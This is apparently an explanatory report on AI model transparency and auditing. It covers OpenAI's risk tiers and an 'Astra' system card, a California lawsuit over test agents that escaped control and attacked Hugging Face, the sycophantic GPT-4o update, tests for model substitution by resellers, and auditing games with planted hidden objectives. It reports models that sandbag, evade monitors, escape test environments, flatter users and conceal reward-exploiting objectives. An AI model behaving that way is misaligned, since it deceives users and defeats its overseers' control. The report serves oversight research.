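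Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on the exact wording. In the framework, it promises to document the results of its risk assessments in a report, and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches. It does not expressly promise to publish a tier, and says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It has not defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, so it could hardly have assigned one. It also calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

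So the accusation that OpenAI failed to publish four promised numbers goes too far, but a narrower version is more convincing. OpenAI promised details of its assessment for loss of control, but the Preparedness Framework has no category of that name, as the Midas Project points out. Under the framework, OpenAI rates a model's ability to improve itself, which it counts as one part of the risk, but not the model's ability to escape human oversight.

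OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains much of the evidence for such an assessment. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its written reasoning is harder to monitor. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

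It is difficult to tell from these findings which tier Astra belongs in. A model in the first tier for loss of control deceives people only "in narrow, highly prompted scenarios". A model in the second is about as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can "reliably" evade detection across a variety of tests, including tests that monitor its reasoning. Astra evaded monitors because testers told it to, which fits the first tier, but it did so in more than one kind of test, which points towards the second. OpenAI has far more data than it published and could have stated the tier in a sentence. Without that statement, a bank that wants to give Astra access to its systems has to guess which tier applies.

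A published risk tier would not have shown the bank which safeguards applied to Astra. OpenAI says in the framework that it tailors safeguards to a model's capability, but it does not list the safeguards for each tier. It gives more detail in the system card, where it describes how it encrypts saved copies of Astra, monitors the model's use of tools and alerts staff who can stop it. OpenAI revised the card several times in September, but the change log up to September 29 does not list any added risk tiers.

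### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit centres on the attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. Bonta brought it under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it is not a ruling on the Midas Project's complaint and may not be a response to it.

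California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. Bonta also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

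No court has tested these allegations yet, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI has acknowledged the July attack and says it has since isolated its test environments better and added monitoring. But if the numbers are right, the public did not know about roughly two thirds of the incidents. That omission matters more than the missing tiers because a list of incidents would let outsiders judge for themselves rather than rely on the tier the company assigns.

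### An unannounced change to GPT-4o

Developers can also change a model already in use without documenting the change. OpenAI began sending an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

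OpenAI expected its change to ChatGPT to be a "fairly subtle update" and did not announce it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the company admitted that its release notes also contained too little information about the changes. Many users complained about ChatGPT's new manner, but they had no way to find out what OpenAI had altered.

In its first explanation, published a few days before that account, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called the post "relatively thin" and found it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all.

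The May account is much more useful because it describes the training. In later training, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which rewarded agreement because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

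OpenAI's tests did not detect the problem. Its standard tests of behaviour generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, which is unsurprising because the model flattered its users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test before launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had explicitly discouraged it in the published specification for its models.

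Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good measurements and chose to launch the update, which it now says was the wrong decision.

A system card for the update might therefore have wrongly reassured readers. It would probably have reported good scores and left out a few testers' vague unease. A careful reader could have noticed that the listed tests did not include one for sycophancy, but only someone who already suspected the problem would have looked. A plain release note saying that OpenAI was now training the model partly on thumbs-up ratings might have been more useful, because researchers who study sycophancy would have known what to check.

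OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

### What users lacked, and for how long

The table sets out what each developer published about safety and when.

| Model | Available from | What the developer published | When |
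|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | A six-page model card, then a longer report | After 22 days, then in late June |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | A short model card, but no technical report | At launch |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No system card | |
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | Thin release notes, then two explanations | The explanations came after the rollback had begun |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | A model card | August 2025 |
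| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 (preview), July 2026 | One system card for the preview and one for the full release, both without the framework's risk tiers | The first during the preview, the second on July 9, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | A long system card without the framework's risk tiers | At launch |

Google and xAI released Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 weeks before publishing safety documents for them, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its own system card. In each case, people could build products on the model knowing little more than its benchmark scores and the developer's reputation. The GPT-4o update lasted less than a week, but it reached the most people who had not chosen to try anything new, whereas programmers who tried Gemini in March 2025 knew that it was a new model. OpenAI said at the time that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

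Users of GPT-5.6 and Astra were much better informed. They lacked one assessment, and Astra's users had much of the evidence behind it.

### Whether anyone came to harm

To trace an injury to a missing document, someone would have to show that the model's behaviour caused the injury, that the document would have contained a relevant warning, and that somebody would have acted on it. Google's critics did not attempt this, and the lawmakers' complaint was about trust and the precedent for more powerful models rather than an injured user.

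The GPT-4o update comes closest to a case in which missing documentation harmed users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, and it could have given the same reply to someone who really had the illness. But the cause was a fault in training that OpenAI had not tested for, so the company had no test result to disclose. An announcement might have made some users warier of the model's praise, though probably few people in distress would have read the release notes first.

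Lawsuits over GPT-4o do not settle the question either, because they concern the product as sold since May 2024 rather than the few days of the April update. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), two legal groups filed seven suits in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If those warnings existed, a candid system card would have contained that kind of information.

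The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have brought a separate case. He died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the update, so the update cannot have contributed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to five customer datasets, according to the company. But experimental models carried out the attack from inside OpenAI's test environment, and a risk tier in a public card would not have made that environment more secure. If OpenAI had disclosed earlier escapes, other companies might have prepared for one, although nobody has shown that Hugging Face would have.

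The lack of a traceable injury is only weak evidence that late documentation is harmless. To connect an injury to a fault in a model, an investigator needs to know which version the person was using, what the developer had tested and what had recently changed, and these facts were missing. For the GPT-4o update, they became public only because the model's flattery was obvious enough to embarrass OpenAI. A change that made the model slightly worse at spotting drug interactions might never have prompted an explanation.

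### How typical these cases are

Journalists and campaigners mostly choose cases in which a famous company appears to have broken a promise. They rarely cover small developers that made no promises and published no documents, or companies that published good system cards on time. The cases they choose therefore can't show how often documents are late.

Disclosure counts are better evidence and suggest that late or missing safety results were normal in 2025. Only four of the 13 companies in that year's transparency index published risk tests at release. OpenAI was one of the four, for o3, which it released the same week as GPT-4.1. Google attracted more criticism than companies that disclosed less, partly because it had made promises and partly because more people cared about its model.

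OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows what a developer can publish on launch day. It covered jailbreaks, hidden malicious instructions, protections for teenagers and the model's behavior when acting on its own, and it included the unwelcome finding about monitoring. The Midas Project could point to a missing assessment because it could compare a detailed card with a framework.

The Astra card also contained mistakes, which OpenAI corrected. On September 9, it added that observing no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in all situations. On September 22, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong settings. A hospital that had relied on the original scores could find the correction in a dated list at the top of the card.

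## Experiments that identify a hosted model from its answers

The corrected card for GPT-6 Astra is useful only to customers whose requests reach GPT-6 Astra. Many people buy access from resellers, also called relays or gateways, which receive a request through their own API and pass it on to a model. A reseller can save money by secretly using a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) points out that a reseller may also drop part of a long conversation before passing it on. Even when customers buy directly from a developer, their model may change without notice. Researchers have tried to find out from answers alone whether an endpoint serves the model it names, and whether that model has changed.

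### A test with one question

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question in different ways. An auditor therefore has to compare how often each answer comes up. Suppose the real model gives answer A 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute gives it 55% of the time. The auditor puts the question n times to the endpoint and n times to a copy of the real model that they trust. The number needed is roughly

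n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the substitute, which statisticians call the test's power. With rates of 0.70 and 0.55, n comes to about 160.

The auditor needs many more answers if the reseller substitutes only some of the time. If the reseller sends half its requests to the cheaper model, answer A comes up 62.5% of the time, and the auditor needs about 620 answers from each side. If it sends one request in five, the auditor needs more than 3,700. Substituting less often makes the reseller harder to detect but also saves it less money. The auditor's best response is to find questions on which the models differ more. If one model gave answer A 90% of the time and the other 10%, a handful of answers would be enough.

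### Comparing whole passages

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended the comparison to longer text. They had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, for up to 50 tokens, about ten times per snippet. Two continuations of that length are hardly ever identical, so counting identical answers does not work. Instead, the team took pairs of continuations of the same snippet and counted the positions at which both had the same token. Their statistic, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

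(average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, the statistic should be close to zero. For example, if two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two of the endpoint's answers at 14, and one answer from each set at 9, the statistic is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. To test whether 8 is unusually large, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 8 or more, the auditor concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference.

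Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. They quantized some, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory, and watermarked others. With ten answers per snippet, the test's median power was 77.4%, though it was much weaker against the mildest quantization. When the team substituted a different model, the test always detected the change, except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75%.

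"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, run in the summer of 2024 at less than a dollar per audit. Each endpoint claimed to serve one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run the originals and compare the answers. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from the originals. To be cautious, the researchers set the false-alarm rate at 1%, accepted either of two common levels of precision as genuine, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of ten repeated tests went against it.

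A difference in answers does not prove that a provider is serving a cheaper model. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, but in the example Gao and colleagues print, Perplexity's answers varied less than the reference answers, which a mishandled randomness setting could cause. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded that company and states that no provider saw the work before publication.

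### What a dishonest provider can get away with

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well tests that identify a model from its answers would work against a provider that wanted to cheat. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four models to tell the original from quantized copies. The classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When asked what it was, a model usually named its family and developer, but it gave correct details about its size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could often make it claim to be another company's model.

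The test from Gao and colleagues also did badly, detecting one common form of quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. On larger models, Cai and colleagues found that when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version, the test caught it about 5% of the time, no more often than it would falsely flag an honest provider. Exam scores were little help, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

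A quantized copy is nearly the same model as the original, which makes these results less alarming. A customer who cannot tell the two apart in thousands of answers may be overpaying, but is probably not getting much worse work. The findings matter more for research that needs an exact model, and for rare failures that an average score would not show.

Replacing one model with a quite different one is a bigger change, and detecting it now takes very few queries. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used five simple questions that ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. When asked to choose at random, models pick some options much more often than others, and the favoured options differ between models. They asked each question 50 times and compared the answers with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint.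 They ran a standard chi-squared test on each question and combined the five results so that a very strong difference on one question can dominate.

The experiment covered 16 models and all 240 possible substitutions of one for another. For the four models examined most closely, the test was correct in more than 99.5% of cases and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. That average makes the test look slightly better than it is, because 15 of every 16 cases were substitutions, so a test that always reported a substitution would have scored 94%. A test with an overall score of 99.5% could still wrongly report a substitution for up to 8% of audits of endpoints serving the correct model, although this test's nominal false-positive rate is 5%.

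The main weakness is that changed settings can look like a changed model. Miao and colleagues kept the real model in place and altered its instructions or randomness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after large ones, such as giving it a persona or telling it to prefer the last option. A reseller could also evade the test by recognising repeated requests, such as 50 for a random colour, and sending them to the real model.

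### What people found at resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code accompanying research papers for unofficial resellers. These businesses sell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers do not offer it, often without saying who runs them. The team found 17 resellers, used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. A published result attributed to GPT-5 may therefore come from another model.

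Between September and December 2025 they tested 24 endpoints at three of these resellers with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. Eleven of the 24 (46%) matched a model other than the one advertised. To measure the tool's error rates, they set up six endpoints of their own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised models as substitutes 3% of the time and missed actual substitutes 5% of the time. The corresponding error rates for the test from Gao and colleagues were 4.7% and 18.7%.

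At a 3% error rate, fewer than one of 24 endpoints serving the advertised model should fail, but 11 failed, so something was probably wrong at many of them. LLMmap's matches are less reliable evidence of which models were running instead. In at least four of the 11 failures, it matched the endpoint to a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller has little reason to make that substitution. At two resellers, it matched "GPT-5" to a small open model, GLM-4-9B, but those endpoints scored only two to eight points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done far worse. LLMmap returns the closest entry in its database even when no entry is very close, and these matches were much looser than the match for the official GPT-5.

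A model can also pass an identity check and still perform far worse than the official version. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its advertised identity at all three resellers, but it scored about 37% through them on questions from the US medical licensing exam, against 83.8% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off most of the model's reasoning to save money. Answers cut off too early might also explain the low score. In either case, a hospital that checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

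Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it could usually answer but at least two cheaper models could not, and asked each question five times. They compared the results with answers from the official API collected for the same round of tests. Seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices differed from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst reseller got 41% of the Opus questions right, compared with 100% for the official API.

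The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and accuracy. Customers therefore cannot rely on a high price as a sign of honesty.

Wu and colleagues also mixed official answers with those of cheaper models to measure how often their test would miss a substitution. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers attributed to Astra, they detected it every time. With GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same company as Astra, they detected the substitution 4% of the time when Luna supplied a quarter of the answers and 78% when it supplied half. They raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated comparisons of each official model with itself, but those simulations reused the same few sets of answers.

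They then retested 35 pairings of a reseller and a model 11 to 18 days later. Nine differed from the official model both times, seven differed only once, and 19 differed neither time. One reseller's Astra matched the official version in the first round but was 25 points worse in the second, a difference that the first check alone would have missed. Some of its answers stated that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. This would fit a reseller sending part of its traffic to an older model.

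Some of the problems were unrelated to which model was answering. Four resellers returned requests to use tools, which the researchers had forbidden. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. On one question, the official count was 36 and three resellers reported about 4,400. Either a long hidden instruction or false accounting would explain the higher counts. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and that reseller had charged for the extra tokens. They found no harmful code or links inserted into any of 3,332 answers.

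### Detecting changes over time

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's early study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), prompted much of this work. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and many readers took this as evidence that OpenAI had made the model less capable.

The objection is that the test measured how the model tended to answer rather than what it could do. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall in accuracy to GPT-4 following that request less often. If half the numbers are prime, a model that skips the reasoning and gives the same reply to every number will be right about half the time, even if it could have worked out the answers. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same months, which also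 counts against a simple account of decline. The objection is convincing about ability, but a change in how a model answers can still cause problems for a product that depended on its earlier behaviour.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI had released separately. Detecting unannounced changes requires repeated testing, and long exams are too expensive for that. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper signal in the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some APIs can return along with the answer. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the probabilities. Because these vary slightly between requests, the test compares averages over many requests.

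The researchers tested their method on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open models. Given one altered and one unaltered model, their measure was higher for the altered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the test from Gao and colleagues. The researchers estimated that hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices would cost 14 cents a year with their method and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test.

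The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. All but three were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The number of real changes is unknown because xAI and Fireworks did not reply to the team, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. The method also does not work on most endpoints, because it needs probabilities and only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter returned them.

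A later method, presented by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text of a model's answers. The researchers set randomness to its minimum and searched for short prompts to which a model still gave more than one first word. Two words are almost equally likely to come first in the answer to such a prompt, so a tiny change to the model makes one of them disappear. Checking five prompts three times each detected altered models about as well as tracking probabilities did. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried.

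In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues saw eight lasting changes. A public notice directly confirmed one of these, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice the size. Two others may have been similar swaps. Providers do not always know about such changes. The paper cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

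### Whether one model derives from another

Cursor reportedly built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Customers got the product they had ordered but did not know which model it was based on. A test to identify the original model has to detect what remains of it after further training and ignore what that training changed.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether two models are related by measuring how often the models give similar outputs and comparing the result with the similarity between models known to be unrelated. In two collections totalling more than 600 models, they found 80–90% of the related pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs they identified as related really were.

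Those figures may not apply to commercial products. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model. The share of correct matches also depends on how many of the tested pairs are related. When an unidentified model is compared with hundreds of candidates, nearly all of them unrelated, a larger share of the matches is likely to be false. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes methods that predict kinship from similar outputs as "not always reliable".

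*Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only text from the suspect model but requires the original model's logits, the raw scores it gives to every possible next token. A developer who thinks somebody has copied its model could use the test, as could an outsider if the suspected original has public weights, as Kimi K2.5 does. The test assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it, so a company that tries to hide a model's origin might still succeed.

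### The missing reference

Most of these tests compare an endpoint with something the auditor already trusts. For an open model this can be the published weights. For a proprietary model it is the developer's own API, which nobody outside the developer can check against an independent copy. An anonymous model has no official version, so the people who tried to identify Ox Alpha had to compare it with a series of models they suspected were related to it.

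| Test | What the tester needs | Use on an anonymous model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with an official version | Trusted access to the advertised model | None, because the maker has not said which model it is |
| Matching answers to a database | Answers from many candidate models | Finds the nearest candidate, even if the right one is missing |
| Testing for derivation | A suspected original, sometimes with its internal scores | Can support or weaken a particular suspicion |
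| Tracking token probabilities | Earlier results from the same endpoint, and an API that returns probabilities | Can detect a change |
| Tracking tied answers | Earlier results from the same endpoint, and control of the randomness setting | Can detect a change |

Customers of an anonymous model can therefore find out fairly cheaply whether it has changed since they started using it, but they have to test it on their own work to learn whether it was good when they started.

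### Proof from the hardware

Cai and colleagues think the strongest remedy is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, and signs it with a key that the customer can trace to the chip's manufacturer. A customer who knows the correct hash can check that the right model is running without statistical tests or access to the weights.

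Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model running on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at a time, the first token took 16% longer to arrive, but total output fell by less than 3%. That small loss of output matters most to providers, because they charge by the token. The slowdown could be different for leading models, which run on many chips at once. The purely mathematical alternative is much slower, taking several minutes to prove one result from a 13-billion-parameter model, according to the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues.

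The main obstacle to attestation is that providers have to choose to offer it, and those with something to hide have the least reason to do so. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody has to publish the correct hash. A reseller between the provider and the customer could still alter an answer or a bill unless the signature covers those as well.

Attestation would suit anonymous models because a maker could publish a hash of the weights without giving its name. Users could then be sure that they were getting the same weights every day, though they still would not know who had trained them or on what data.

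### A routine for deployers

Suppose a software company wants to use an undocumented model to sort its customers' bug reports. It should start with about 300 old reports that its staff have already sorted, and remove anything that identifies a customer. It should then run the reports through the model in at least three separate sessions and keep every answer, with the date, the settings and the token counts. Even if the model makes no serious mistake on the 300 reports, its failure rate could still be 1%, by the 3/n rule. The company should also ask the model simple choice questions like those of Miao and colleagues, a few hundred times each, to record how it behaves now.

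If the endpoint claims to serve a named model, the company should put the same questions to the developer's own API and compare the answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend four checks: at least 24 LLMmap prompts, the test from Gao and colleagues, three benchmark sessions to see whether accuracy or speed is unstable, and a search for the legal entity behind the service. They advise avoiding any endpoint that fails one of them. An anonymous model automatically fails the search, and LLMmap and the Gao test have no claimed identity to check. That is a good reason not to use an anonymous model in research that names the model tested, but a company that only sorts bug reports might reasonably accept the risk.

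The company should then repeat the choice questions every day, which costs a few cents, and mix them in with its ordinary requests to make them harder to spot. The usual 5% threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so the company needs a stricter one. A 0.1% threshold would produce about one every three years. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash remained identifiable while its accuracy collapsed, the company should also rerun the 300 reports about once a month. It would probably notice a fall in accuracy from 95% to 88%, but could easily miss a fall to 93%.

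No test makes it safe to send confidential material to an unknown operator, so the company should keep passwords, unpublished code and personal data out of its requests. Wu and colleagues advise enforcing permissions in the customer's own software, since some resellers returned tool requests that the customer had forbidden. A model that sorts bug reports doesn't need to send emails or delete files, so the company's program should refuse if it tries. A spending cap and occasional checks of the token count for a very short request would limit losses from padded bills.

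The company also needs a fallback, because an undocumented service can shut down. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues found had closed by the time the team wrote its paper. The fallback should be a documented model from another supplier or an open-weight model on the company's own machines. Staff should run the same 300 reports through it in advance, so they know what accuracy to expect and can switch the day an alarm goes off.

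These checks could take less than a day's work a month, and they would catch most large changes. The company could not learn from them who made the model, what data went into it, why it changed, or whether the maker had found dangerous behaviour and released the model anyway. It also could not learn what happens to its requests, since, as Wu and colleagues note, a reseller can return correct answers and still store every conversation.

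## What auditors find when they are given more or less access

Researchers can measure how much access helps auditors by hiding something in a model and giving auditors different levels of access to it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a language model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to write whatever a reward model would score highly, whether or not that helped the user. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

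Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour without knowing what the researchers had done to it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, tried unusual prompts and examined the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find it.

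One team's failure is very little evidence about query-only access in general. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be this one. The team also lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure does not show which of them mattered. It may well have been the data, which included documents describing the reward models' errors. A team that could search those documents could find something close to a written description of the fault. The training data of a commercial model with an accidental fault would rarely contain such a description.

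Taylor and colleagues ran a similar game in 2025 with models that deliberately did badly on ability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Query-only access was not enough to identify these models. This is less surprising than the failure in the earlier game, because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like a real mistake.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because afterwards they know the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which they could run as often as they liked. They planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One copy flattered every user, another quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gave only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

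The team planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that displayed it or with documents that described it. It then trained each copy not to confess, using a milder or a stronger method. This gave four training combinations for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models in total.

The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until the agent had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an audit report that listed nine nonexistent faults and one real one would be of limited use to a regulator.

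The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it had only ordinary chat. The table compares this rate with the results for several of the tools the team added.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it requires | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | Queries without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | Control of the chat format | 53.2% |
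| Continuing an answer that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | Control of the answer's opening words | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditing program | Queries | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Access to its internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked without using the model's internals, by making the model write something other than a normal reply to a user. This sometimes brought out what it had learned to hide in normal replies. For example, the copy that praised Anthropic's staff invented users who said they worked at Anthropic when the agent had it write the user's side of a conversation. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the copies with milder training against confession. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped with that behaviour.

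Most of the improvement came from the helper model, because it wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where raw text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

Inside access helped with some models. Among copies that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the milder training against confession, the five inside tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One such copy was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Ordinary chat exposed this in one of 16 runs. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into nameable features exposed it in eight, and one that describes the activity in plain language exposed it in 14. But continuing an answer with a helper model exposed it in 15 runs without inside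 access.

On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with tools that access the model's internals than with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty hurt the agent's results in nearly every setting, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them.

These results are evidence against the simple claim that auditors with the weights will find more. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary customer can do without the weights. A customer may be able to send messages and set instructions but not remove the chat format or make the model write the user's messages, in which case the 35.5% figure is more relevant. The team did not test its helper model with plain chat, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on those extra controls.

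The experiment also left out the inside access that documentation provides. The agent never saw the training data, the developer's test results or a description of how the model was made. Its tools for reading and steering the model's internal activity are still crude, and the agent was itself a small model that often failed to use good evidence. In one case, the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests. A tool pointed directly to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A skilled human auditor might have done much better with the same clue.

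Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than real ones, since training a finished model to do one narrow thing leaves traces. Even so, the average success rate was only 22.2% on the hardest group, the copies that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on these copies. If a fault in a commercial model were hidden that well, auditors with either kind of access would probably miss it.

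Researchers can calculate such rates only because they planted what the auditors had to find. Auditors who find nothing in a commercial product usually can't tell whether they missed something. Hospitals can tell for some products, because they eventually learn which patients fell ill.

### A sepsis predictor in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a proprietary model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems commonly adopt such tools without first checking them on their own patients.

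In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients. They found that it was much less accurate than Epic had reported and missed most of the patients who developed sepsis. Researchers usually summarise such a model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Across several outside studies, the AUC of Epic's model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

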